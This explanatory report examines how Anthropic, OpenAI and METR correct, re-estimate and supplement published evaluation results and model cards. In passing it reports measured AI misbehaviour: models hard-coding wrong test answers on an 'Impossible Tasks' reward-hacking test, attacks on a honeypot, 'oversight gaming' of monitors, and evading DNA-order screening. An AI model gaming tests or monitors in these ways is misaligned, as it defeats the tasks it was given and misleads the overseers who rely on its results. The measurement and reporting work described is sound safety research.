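# When and how AI developers should revise published evaluation results and model cards

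## What do AI developers publish about a model, and what does it mean to update it?

AI developers usually release a new model with documents that describe it and report its test results. Some tests measure ability, such as the share of programming problems the model solves, and others measure safety, such as how often it helps with a harmful request. Researchers cite these results, sometimes for years, and customers use them to compare models.

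Published results can turn out to be wrong or go out of date. A developer may discover that it ran a test with the wrong settings, a test's creators may fix faulty questions, or a company may replace the model behind a product but keep the product's name. Whether the developer should then change what it has published depends on whether the number was right when measured and whether it still describes what people use. Even a correctly measured number can be useless if the model has since been replaced.

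### The documents

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the model card, a document that describes a trained model, including its intended uses, limits and test results. They envisioned one or two pages, and their examples were small systems, a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments. Two prompts in their template are relevant to revision. Under "Model date", developers state when they built the model. Under "Model version", they state which version it is and how it differs from earlier ones, so that readers can tell whether they have the latest and can match known bugs to the right version.

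Their toxicity card shows why this matters. It covers a classifier from Perspective API, a service that scores online comments, and prints results for version 1 beside results for version 5. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 was much more even. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers should update the card with each new release. In their example, updating meant adding a second set of results while keeping the poor figures for version 1.

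A system card is a longer document, usually published at release, that reports a model's safety and capability tests and describes its safeguards. The term's origin is somewhat unclear, but Fakier's *System Cards Go Hard*, a post on a software vendor's blog, credits Meta researchers with the first use and points to OpenAI's cards for the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and for GPT-4 in March 2023. System cards have since become much longer, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 runs to more than 150 pages.

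Developers sometimes report results for an updated model in an addendum, a separate document that leaves the original model card in place, instead of writing a new card. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, from 2024, explains that the company chose this format because it regarded the model as an evolution of the Claude 3 family. OpenAI also uses addenda, and its *GPT-5 System Card Addendum* provides updated baseline safety figures for GPT-5.1.

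Developers also publish a launch post, a blog announcement with a table comparing the model's scores with those of rival models. For a time, Anthropic put most capability results in launch posts and reserved its model cards for safety, until the Opus 4.5 card included the launch-post scores as well. This is convenient for readers, but it puts the same number in two places. In early September 2026, OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed a score of 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), after a correction later that month, gives 64.7%.

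Independent leaderboards, on which outside organisations run many models through the same tests, could catch such discrepancies, but their coverage is limited. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 public results and found that 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard test) had results from only one party. If a developer leaves a wrong number uncorrected, there is therefore usually no other published figure to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 of 181 groups of results diverged by more than the paper's 5% threshold.

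### What one score consists of

OpenAI's launch table gives GPT-6 Astra 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer. Readers can learn little from this score unless they know the test conditions, starting with which model OpenAI tested.

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, with its own permanent identifier. An alias is a name that the developer can later point to a newer snapshot. For example, "gpt-4-0613" is a snapshot and "gpt-4" is an alias. Public reports use such names interchangeably, so Reuel and colleagues had to reconcile them. Versions that share a name can differ substantially. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the 15 August and 3 October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model, both of which users saw as "GPT-5 Instant". Anthropic runs safety tests on several snapshots during training, and many of its dangerous-capability figures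 come from whichever snapshot scored highest, which may not be the one it released.

For the test version, OpenAI's table specifies the OSWorld release of 8 August 2026, an offline subset, and partial credit for unfinished tasks. The harness is the software around a model during a test, which sets its tools, memory and number of steps. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much computation a model spends before it answers. OpenAI reports the highest score at any effort, so a customer using the default setting may get worse results. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* launch post likewise shows the better of the scores with and without extended reasoning. The grader is often another language model following written instructions. A reader can use the date to work out which snapshot an alias pointed to and which release of the test was current.

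The Opus 4.5 card contains several results under more than one setup, which gives an idea of how much each part of a setup can matter. All rows are for Claude Opus 4.5 except the regraded one. A token budget is the maximum number of word fragments the model may use for reasoning.

| What differed | Test | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning budget: 64,000 or 128,000 tokens | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 57.8% / 59.3% |
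| Extended reasoning: off or 64,000 tokens | SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 80.9% / 80.6% |
| Harness: without or with a memory tool | BrowseComp-Plus (document research) | 67.6% / 72.9% |
| Grading instructions: original or Anthropic's, on GPT-5's answers | BrowseComp-Plus | 70.1% / 72.9% |
| Test: original or repaired | τ²-bench, airline section (customer service) | 70.1% / 87.8% |

The regrading is the cleanest case. GPT-5's answers were the same text both times, and the score rose by almost three points because Anthropic's instructions marked fewer correct answers as wrong. The memory-tool comparison rests on single runs, so some of that gap may be noise. Still, these differences are as large as the ones people use to rank models: on SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 led its sibling Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 3.7 points. On the original airline test the two siblings were level, and on the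 repaired one they were ten points apart. (A footnote elsewhere in the card gives 67.9% for Opus 4.5 on the original version, where the detailed table has 70.1%.)

Few published scores come with all of this information. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% lacked at least one field needed for a minimal re-run, such as the limit on output length. For the 180 pairings that both a developer and an outsider had reported, developers filled in none of the basic fields, while outsiders filled in an average of 16.6%. These gaps make results harder to check, and they are a bigger problem for anyone reading a revision, because a reader who doesn't know which harness produced the old figure can't tell whether the new one fixes it or measures something else.

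### Five kinds of revision

The word "update" covers at least five different acts:

- Correcting an error. A correction changes a published result that was already wrong at publication. In September 2025 Anthropic replaced incorrect numbers for a test named Claude Code Impossible Tasks in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.
- Adding a new measurement. Anthropic inserted a section on WebArena, a test of web navigation, into the Opus 4.5 card.
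- Re-estimating under a changed test. A re-estimate is a new figure for an already tested model, made with a changed test or method. OpenAI re-ran GPT-5.6 Sol on an updated test of whether a model tries to get around a safety check, and the rate came out at 7.3% instead of 5%.
- Reporting a new model version. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) presented results for Claude Opus 4.1 and left the Opus 4 card standing.
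- Withdrawing a result. OpenAI removed a comparison plot from the GPT-6 Astra card six days after release, "to reduce confusion".

Corrections and re-estimates are easy to confuse because both produce a second number for the same model. The 5% result was accurate for the test as it then stood, and OpenAI kept it in the main text with a note pointing to the newer figures in an appendix. The old HealthBench values came from a misconfigured run, and OpenAI overwrote them.

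A correction can change how a test is described without changing any score. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 has an entry correcting "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". Anyone who tried to reproduce the test under the stated limit before the correction was running a different test.

Developers typically record these acts in a changelog, a dated list of what they changed in a document or model after publication. The Opus 4.5 changelog includes both minor and substantive corrections. One entry records the deletion of a doubled "of". In another, Anthropic replaced a figure for ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle test, and acknowledged that it had misdescribed its training data. The company had trained on the public test puzzles as well as the public training puzzles, but not on the semi-private set used for the reported scores.

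Only the ARC-AGI-1 entry is arguably a material change, meaning one large enough to alter a decision that a reader would base on the published result. Whether a change is material depends on the decision. GPT-6 Astra's score on HealthBench Professional went from 63.4 to 64.7, but it led every rival in OpenAI's launch table with either score, so a buyer who wanted the top scorer would have chosen it both times. A hospital that required a score of at least 64 would have rejected the model based on the first score but not the second.

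Developers leave some changes out of their changelogs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI altered several scores in the Astra launch post after publishing it. A silent update, by contrast, is a change to a deployed system that affects its behaviour and that the developer does not publicly disclose. This is a problem because the published documents stay the same even though the system's behaviour has changed.

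### A record and a description

A model card records what a developer measured on a certain date, but readers also take it as a description of today's product. At launch, the same text can serve both purposes. When the product later changes, the text must be revised to keep describing it accurately, but an edited card no longer shows what the developer knew when it decided to release the model. That is a reason to leave the text alone, apart from marked corrections.

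OpenAI treats the launch values in the GPT-6 Astra card as a record, noting that they reflect the versions it evaluated at the time. But it adds that the comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from what it first published. A reader comparing two OpenAI cards should therefore expect some mismatches that are not errors. Changes to a test cause more mismatches. On a test of whether GPT-5.6 Sol would attack an off-limits "honeypot" planted in a hacking exercise, the Astra launch post gives 48.2%, the main text of the card 55.4%, and the appendix, which used an updated version of the test, 59.6%. Some of that spread may come from differences in what counted as an attack. A reader who saw only one of these figures would have no reason to suspect that the others differed.

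Anthropic (2026) partly separates the two functions. Its Transparency Hub has short, dated summaries of current models that link to the full system cards, so the company can publish current information without rewriting the cards.

Which function matters more depends on the reader, and customers mostly want the description. Model cards seem to affect which models people choose. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found a moderate effect on downloads. Customers can choose the wrong model because a score is wrong or outdated. An outdated score is harder to notice because it is still correct for an earlier version that the customer no longer gets. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), Mamirov, Azmain and Wang name hospitals, schools and public agencies among those who cannot see such version changes, and they write that major capability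 updates rarely lead to new documentation. That last point is more an informed impression than a measurement, because they scored how complete documents were, not how they changed over time.

Researchers rely on the documentation that developers publish. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quoted a passage from the Claude 4 system card when it graded Anthropic's openness about how it acquires training data. If Anthropic had since rewritten that passage without recording the change, nobody could check the grade. Errors in the documentation also carry over into every analysis that uses them. Anyone who relied on the incorrect ARC-AGI-1 entry to study whether models memorise test questions would have started from a false premise.

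Regulators need both, since they ask what a developer knew at release and also what the public is using now. Even accurate model cards are a poor guide to what the public is using. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures*, part of a US government report on AI accountability, pointed out that Google had published a card for its PaLM 2 model but nothing equivalent for Bard, the chat service built on it. The policy staff whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed also had little time to piece together technical details, so they will probably copy a safety figure into their assessments unchanged, even if it is wrong or comes from a superseded version.

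Rival developers copy each other's numbers. Anthropic's launch post for Opus 4.1 cites Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI lists Claude scores on BenchCAD, a design test, that reflect three modifications Anthropic described in its own card. A mistake in one company's card can therefore end up in a competitor's table, and a later correction to the card doesn't correct the copy. For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself, which costs more but protects the comparison from Anthropic's errors, though not from OpenAI's own.

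## How do developers revise published results now?

Anthropic and OpenAI both revise published results either by editing the card and recording the edit in a changelog, or by leaving the card alone and putting the new figures in another document. Anthropic tends to edit when it finds an error, and OpenAI tends to add documents, but each company does both, so the current figure for a model may be in any of several places.

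### Anthropic's changelogs

Anthropic puts the changelog right after the cover. The table below covers the entries in the joint card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and in the cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.8. A numerical entry changes a score, a descriptive entry changes how the card explains a test or a result, and a typographical entry does neither.

| Card | Released | Revised | Days later | Change | Type |
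|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 16 July 2025 | 55 | New footnote; small formatting fixes, such as a comma for a semicolon | Descriptive and typographical |
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 103 | Scores on Claude Code Impossible Tasks | Numerical |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 10 October 2025 | 11 | Name of a cited paper's first author | Typographical |
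| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 3 June 2026 | 6 | Token limit in a test description | Descriptive |

Only one of the four revisions changed a score, and it came the longest after release. Four entries are too few to show a pattern, and time since release is only a rough measure of promptness. The time between Anthropic learning of a mistake and correcting it matters more, but the changelogs don't usually include it. Even time since release takes some work to determine, because the covers of the two 2025 cards give only the month.

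The entries also vary in how much they explain. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic quoted the old and new wording and gave the section number, so readers can see what changed without finding an old copy. The July 2025 entry for Opus 4 records only that Anthropic added footnote 28, so readers have to read the footnote to learn what it is about.

Outsiders can check a changelog by comparing two copies of the card. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' policy documents, compared the 8 July and 14 July 2026 copies of the Claude Sonnet 5 card. Its *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) reports that one sentence was added, one was removed and 251 were changed. Anthropic's changelog, which was itself new in the second copy, listed one change. This was a 10 July update to the section on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, which added a recipe for reproducing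 the result through Anthropic's public developer interface.

Many of the 251 differences ConductAtlas found were changes to spacing, punctuation and page numbers, and it found no apparent change to the safety findings. The added changelog page probably caused a good part of the differences by moving everything after it down a page. A raw comparison can reveal whether a developer left something out of its changelog, but somebody still has to read through all the differences. ConductAtlas gives 14 July as the date the change took effect, but that is the day it captured the new copy, four days after the date in Anthropic's entry.

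### The Impossible Tasks correction

The September 2025 revision deserves a closer look, because it changed a safety finding and Anthropic made it in two documents at different times.

Anthropic built Claude Code Impossible Tasks to measure reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the literal requirements of a task while defeating its purpose. Models worked in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, on programming tasks that had no honest solution because of a planted bug or a missing component. One task was to write a function that calculates integrals. Its fourth test expected 0.152621, but the right answer was about 0.8427, so a model could pass only by writing code that returned the wrong number for that one input. The honest response was to report that the test was broken.

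Anthropic ran the tasks once with minimal instructions and once with an added prompt that told the model not to hard-code test answers and to speak up if the task was unreasonable. A classifier then measured how often each model cheated. The result with the added prompt is useful to customers because it indicates whether a model that tends to cheat will stop when told to.

At release, Anthropic reported that with the added prompt, Opus 4 cheated 5% of the time and Sonnet 4 cheated 10% of the time. The correct figures were 19% and 7%. The error understated Opus 4's cheating rate by almost a factor of four and reversed the order of the two models. By the definition in the previous section, the correction was a material change, at least for a customer choosing between the two for unsupervised coding.

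Anthropic first published the right numbers on 5 August 2025 in the addendum for Opus 4.1, with a footnote acknowledging the error. It didn't explain how it had found the mistake, but releasing a successor would have made it hard to overlook. Opus 4.1 scored 18%, which would have looked like a serious decline from the old 5% in what Anthropic was presenting as an incremental upgrade.

The original card kept the wrong numbers for another 28 days, so anyone who read only the Opus 4 card that August got the wrong ranking. The error stood for roughly fifteen weeks, and for four of them Anthropic knew about it and had published the right figures elsewhere. This is the only case in the table that shows even part of the delay between discovery and correction.

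When Anthropic did edit the card, it recorded the change well. The new footnote gives both the old and the new percentages, and the changelog entry points to the addendum and its date. But Anthropic didn't update the rest of the section to match. In the revised card, the caption under the table still states that Opus 4 performed best with the added prompt and that it may therefore be more steerable than Sonnet 4. The caption also states that the prompt reduced cheating by more than nine times for Opus 4 and 4.5 times for Sonnet 4. On the corrected figures, the reductions are about 2.7 times and 7.3 times. For the addendum, Anthropic wrote a new caption that correctly names Sonnet 4 as the least prone to reward hacking.

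There seems to be a second, less obvious leftover. The section opens with the claim that hard-coding fell by an average of 67% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4, relative to the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. A plain average of the six columns in the corrected table gives the same 69% for Sonnet 4 but only about 61% for Opus 4. Replacing the corrected value with the old 5% raises the Opus 4 average to 66%. Anthropic doesn't explain its method, so this isn't conclusive, but it looks as though the company corrected the table and forgot to update the average calculated from it.

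Only part of the September edit corrected errors. Anthropic also re-estimated the scores from the runs without the added prompt, using a larger sample, though the old scores weren't mistakes. It called these changes minor and didn't list the old values. Judging by the ratios in the old caption, the old scores were probably around 45% or slightly higher, compared with 51% now. Anthropic distinguished the two kinds of change in the footnote, but described the whole edit in the changelog as fixing "incorrect evaluation numbers".

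The addendum corrects another error that the original card's changelog doesn't mention. It concerns a test of whether a model can get DNA orders past the screening that companies use to catch dangerous sequences. Anthropic noted that the Claude 4 card had displayed the scores for two of the five criteria incorrectly, and it printed a corrected chart for all models. It didn't give the old and new values, so a reader would have to compare the two charts by eye to find out how large the error was. The omission from the changelog is more troubling than it would be for a coding test, because Anthropic uses this test, among others, to judge whether a model could help make biological weapons.

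### What Anthropic revises without touching the old card

When Anthropic changes a test, it usually leaves the old score in place and reports a new score for the old model in the next card. The Opus 4 card says the model responded harmlessly to 98.43% of clearly harmful requests. The Opus 4.1 addendum gives 97.27% for the same model, after Anthropic added policy areas, replaced some prompts and restricted the test to English. The Sonnet 4.5 card repeats the lower figure.

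Neither number is wrong, but comparing scores from different documents can mislead. A reader who took Opus 4's score from its own card and Opus 4.1's 98.76% from the addendum would see an improvement of a third of a percentage point, when the improvement on the same test was about one and a half points.

Anthropic revises its overall risk judgements in the same way. According to the Opus 4.8 card, the company regularly publishes Risk Reports that each cover all its models, and each system card describes only how a new model affects the latest assessment. The Opus 4.8 card states its conclusion about one kind of misalignment risk by comparison with an earlier document on another model, Claude Mythos Preview. A later Risk Report can therefore supersede a card's conclusion without any change to the card's text.

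In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk, the risk that a model behaves in ways the company didn't intend, from very low to low. It did so because incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain. Anthropic published the change in a Risk Report and repeats it in the summaries of newer models on its Transparency Hub. Someone reading a model card from earlier in the year has to know to look in one of those places to learn of the change.

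The Opus 4.8 card uses one sentence to extend the conclusions of several older cards to a reworded threshold. The threshold covers models that could help create novel chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic had changed its wording from significantly helping a capable team to replacing scarce expert knowledge. Anthropic wrote that the arguments in past cards for why a model hadn't crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one. That claim rests on Anthropic's reading of its past arguments and not on new tests.

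### OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub

In May 2025 OpenAI launched its Safety Evaluations Hub, a single web page with current safety scores for several models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 (Engadget, *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*). The scores covered false statements, harmful content, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and how well models followed instructions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI as explaining that system cards describe safety at launch, whereas the hub would let it share results on an ongoing basis.

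This would have let customers see how the models on offer compare today without piecing the answer together from dated documents, as they must with changelogs and addenda. But OpenAI promised only to update the page "periodically", with no schedule, so nobody could say that an update was late. It is unclear how often OpenAI refreshed the scores. The company also chose which results to include, so, as Engadget pointed out, there was no guarantee that it would share every problem it found. It advised readers to consult the system cards for a fuller picture.

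OpenAI has since given prominence to another site. ConductAtlas archived a version of the company's main safety page that directs readers to a "deployment safety hub". Despite the similar name, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* is organised quite differently. It collects cards, addenda and updates, each about a particular release. Recent entries include an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra and a system card for GPT-6 Cyber. Readers can follow what OpenAI published and when, but they have to work out which documents apply to the model they are using.

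A customer who wants the safety record of GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, has to check at least three documents. In September 2026, OpenAI added information about Luna to the GPT-6 Astra card, in an appendix shared with GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's site also lists an October 2026 update for Sol and Luna together, and an addendum for Luna alone dated 29 October.

### New versions under old names

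OpenAI also publishes separate cards for updates that keep a model's name. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) came out on 6 August, four weeks after the original GPT-5.6 card. ChatGPT users got new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, while people using ChatGPT Work or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, stayed on the old ones, so two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol were in use at once. OpenAI called them the July and August versions and stated that the August versions did not replace the July ones.

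The labels help because the scores differ a lot. On HealthBench Professional, Sol scores 60.5 in the July card and 54.0 in the August card, while Luna scores 55.7 and 44.1. A reader who missed the month would think one of the cards was wrong or the models had become much worse. OpenAI presents Sol's August score as a gain because GPT-5.5 Instant, the model Sol was replacing in ChatGPT, had scored 38.4.

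Some of the difference may come from the settings. For the August card, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning effort available in the product, because most people use that setting. OpenAI doesn't say explicitly whether it did the same for the health tests, so readers can't tell from the two cards how much of the drop comes from the new version and how much from less reasoning. OpenAI could have resolved this by re-running the July version at the August settings and publishing the results in an addendum.

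OpenAI's addendum on GPT-5 Instant reports results for both the August and October 2025 versions on new tests of how ChatGPT handles signs of mental distress. The August results give readers a baseline for direct comparison, but they are not in the GPT-5 card.

### The warning about older scores

OpenAI attaches a general warning to many of its safety tables. It advises readers not to compare the scores directly with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and data keep changing. The warning appears in the July and August GPT-5.6 cards and in the September GPT-6 Astra card.

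The warning is justified, because a trend plotted from successive cards would combine different measurements. In the July card OpenAI merged its "harassment" category into "hate" and renamed "violence" as "gore". By September the main measure had a new name and covered what a model does as well as what it writes. OpenAI had also retired two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, because recent models were scoring too close to the maximum.

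Sometimes OpenAI explains a particular mismatch. In the card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse and act on the web, OpenAI reported better factual accuracy results for the older model o3 than it had in o3's own card. It pointed out the difference and explained that it was comparing the agent with a version of o3 that could browse. This is much more useful than a general caution because readers learn what changed and in which direction.

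The general caution leaves more work to the reader because it doesn't identify which scores changed or why. OpenAI also isn't consistent about which models it used for its comparison figures. In one part of the GPT-5.6 card, the figures come from "recent snapshots" of older models, and in another from the "latest versions", which may not be the same. Customers who still use an older model that OpenAI left out of the newest table have a score for it, but OpenAI has told them not to compare that score with current ones.

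### OpenAI's edits to its own cards

OpenAI edits cards in place too. It published the PDF of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July 2026. The web version has the same title and publication date but contains a passage marked "Added August 3, 2026". In it, OpenAI reports how well the GPT-5.6 models withstood GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it trained to find prompt injections. The PDF has neither the passage nor a change log. Readers of the two versions could cite the same title and date but disagree about whether OpenAI had tested the models against GPT-Red.

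The change log of the GPT-6 Astra card has six entries, dated 6, 19 and 26 days after release. One is the HealthBench correction. Two add appendices about other products, one on Sol and Luna and one on "dots", a kind of always-on agent. Another points readers to results from updated alignment tests.

The remaining two entries, both from 9 September, record rewritten explanations. In one, OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model and added that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. In the other, it redefined "oversight gaming", which is when a model acts on its reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored in a way that undermines the test. OpenAI mentioned no corrected score in either entry. But a reader who had taken the original alignment section as strong evidence of safety might trust the model less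 after reading the revised one, so an edit to the description alone can be material.

OpenAI's log is less informative than Anthropic's footnote in one respect, because its HealthBench entry gives the cause of the error but not the old or new scores. Readers need an earlier copy to find out how far off the original scores were. The log also leaves out the changes to launch-post scores that Fortune (2026) reported.

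### Editing in place compared with adding documents

Editing a card in place is clearly better for readers looking up a number than publishing the correction in a separate document. Most readers arrive through a search or a link, and few will check whether a later document contradicts the card. Anthropic's August 2025 addendum had the right Impossible Tasks figures but didn't help people who read only the original card. The DNA screening correction is a worse case because it never appeared in the original card's changelog.

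Adding a document preserves the launch record better than editing the card. An edited card can provide the same history only if the developer records the old value. Anthropic did this for the main Impossible Tasks error, but OpenAI didn't for HealthBench.

Editing can also leave a card inconsistent. A score in a long card usually supports other statements, such as a caption, an average or a conclusion in the summary, and whoever corrects the score has to find and update them all. Anthropic missed at least the caption. When it wrote a new document, it had to rewrite the conclusions from the corrected table, and they were correct. This is only one example, but the mistake is easy to make, so other cards of more than a hundred pages probably contain similar outdated statements.

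Revisions are easier to cite and to match with saved copies when they are published as separate documents. Once a developer edits a card, its title and original date no longer identify a single text, as the two versions of the GPT-5.6 card show. Anthropic's changelogs help because a reader can cite the date of the last entry. However, the Opus 4.1 addendum links to the Claude 4 card at two file addresses, which suggests that more than one version was online and that an old link may lead to uncorrected figures.

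One addendum is easy to follow, but by the third, readers need to know the order, which versions each covers and whether the tests stayed the same. OpenAI and Anthropic have both partly addressed this with a short notice in the old document that points to the new one. OpenAI put one in the main text of the Astra card when it updated its alignment tests. In its September 2025 changelog entry, Anthropic named the addendum that first had the correct numbers. Each notice takes only a sentence or two and lets readers still find the original, though Anthropic's would have helped more readers if it had been published with the addendum on 5 August.

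## What should happen to an old score when an error is found or the test is repaired?

A developer has to decide whether the old score needs revising before choosing which document to put the revision in. That decision depends partly on the size of the problem. A difference of one or two points can be large or trivial, depending on how precise the original score was.

### How precise a score is

Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions on a 300-question test correctly. Those questions are a sample of the ones the test's creators could have written, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much scores vary from sample to sample. For a proportion p on n questions, it is

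√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 300, the standard error is √(0.16/300), or about 2.3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, about 4.5 points, so it runs from 75.5% to 84.5%. Halving its width would take four times as many questions. The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If many are variations on the same problem, the true interval is wider.

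Two runs of the same model on the same questions usually agree more closely than this, because the sample of questions doesn't change. A model might always get 210 of the 300 questions right, always get 30 wrong, and have an even chance on each of the other 60. It still averages 80%, but only its results on those 60 vary between runs. The standard deviation between runs is then √(60 × 0.25)/300, or about 1.3 points.

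### Noise and known errors

Random variation between runs is a good reason not to replace a published score with one from a re-run. If one run gives 79% and another gives 81%, neither is more correct, and the best estimate is their average. A developer that allows such replacements will also tend to re-run the tests where its scores were disappointing. Keeping the better of two runs raises the expected score by 0.56 run-to-run standard deviations, even if the model hasn't changed.

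The bias grows with the number of runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. In the example above, that adds about 1.5 points, and taking the best of ten runs would add about 2 points. A rival that published a single run would have to be about 1.5 points better to look equal to the best of five.

Developers sometimes publish maximum scores, as when OpenAI lists the highest score at any reasoning effort. Some of that gain is real because the settings differ, but choosing the highest score after seeing the results also biases it upward. For dangerous capabilities, where Anthropic often uses the highest-scoring snapshot, this bias at least makes the assessment more cautious. A developer that finds it has published the best of five runs without saying so should replace that score with the average of all five, which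 it can calculate from existing results.

A known error is worth correcting even when the right score is well inside the 95% interval. Suppose a wrong setting lowered a model's score by 1.5 points. Noise pushes scores up or down at random, but a wrong setting pushes them the same way every time. If the developer used that setting on ten tests, averaging the results would reduce the noise but not the error. Even for a single test, correcting the score reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error from about 2.8 points to 2.3. This is a modest gain, but the correction takes almost no work once the developer knows the right figure.

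Some corrections add no noise. If 5 of the 300 answers in the key were wrong, the developer can re-mark the model's saved answers, and the change in score, at most 1.7 points, is exact. Anthropic regraded GPT-5's answers on BrowseComp-Plus in this way. The 4.5-point margin doesn't apply to such a change, because it describes how well the 300 questions represent the model's ability.

### METR's larger task suite

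METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, revised its best-known figures, called time horizons, three times in 2026 and published unusually detailed comparisons for the first two revisions. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. To calculate it, METR runs the model on many tasks, mostly in software, fits a curve to its success rate as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

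In January 2026 METR released version 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, expanding the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Most of the removed and altered tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that a model could exploit. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. METR also switched from running the tests on its own software, Vivaria, to using Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops.

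The table shows the results for the models with estimates under both versions in METR's comparison, in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
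| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |

METR pointed out that the new estimates generally fall within the old intervals. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 is an exception, since its new estimate of 3.6 is just below the old lower limit of 4.0. The comparison is also limited reassurance, because METR's intervals allow for a completely new set of tasks, while 155 of the 170 old tasks were still in the suite, some of them altered. Two estimates that share so many tasks should be much closer together than the width of the intervals allows.

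The order of the seven models stayed the same, and the estimates became more precise. For Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, which is still very imprecise. Before the update, an author of METR's original paper wrote that they had no idea whether the model's "true" horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The same author saw little point in caring whether a new model beat the previous best by 10% or 20%.

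METR changed the tasks and the software together, but it ran some models in all four combinations of old and new, which helps separate the two effects. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria, the old software, and 78 in Inspect, the new. On the new tasks it was 116 and 119. So the new tasks account for o3's rise, and the software made little difference on them. The software comparison was noisier for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its horizon on the old tasks rose from 122 minutes to 164 with the new software, even though its task scores showed no statistically significant difference. METR's comparison doesn't separate the repaired tasks from the added ones, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5's rise came from fixing faults in the test.

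### Joining the old and new series

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had version 1.0 estimates. Some of the other 19 were no longer publicly available. Others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR also skipped models that had been far behind the leaders when they came out, because they were unlikely to change the trend.

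The missing scores can't be calculated by multiplying the old ones by a single factor, because the new suite changed some estimates by more than half, in both directions. xAI's Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes on the old suite and got no new estimate in January. Of the models that did, o3 and GPT-5 were the nearest below and above it, and their estimates rose by 29% and 55%. Applying those increases to Grok 4's old score gives a range of 141 to 169 minutes, but that range is extrapolated rather than measured.

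Mixing the two versions is worse, because a developer that updates only some rows of a comparison table can reverse a ranking, even if every number is accurate. Grok 4's old score of 109 minutes is lower than o3's new score of 121, but when METR gave both models the same tasks, Grok 4 led 109 to 94.

To estimate the long-run trend, METR combined the two series, using version 1.0 estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and version 1.1 estimates for later models. Its chart marked the three version 1.0 estimates in both series' colours. On this "stitched" trend, horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019, the same as before, though METR noted that the points fit a straight line slightly less well.

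The figure seems to have stayed the same because two effects cancelled out. The new suite lowered GPT-4's estimates and would probably have lowered those of GPT-3.5 and earlier models too. Because those earlier models kept their old values, the stitched series shows too small a rise between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After GPT-4, it shows a faster rise than the old series did. For the period since 2023, where METR could compare the two versions without carrying over old values, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. For the period since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

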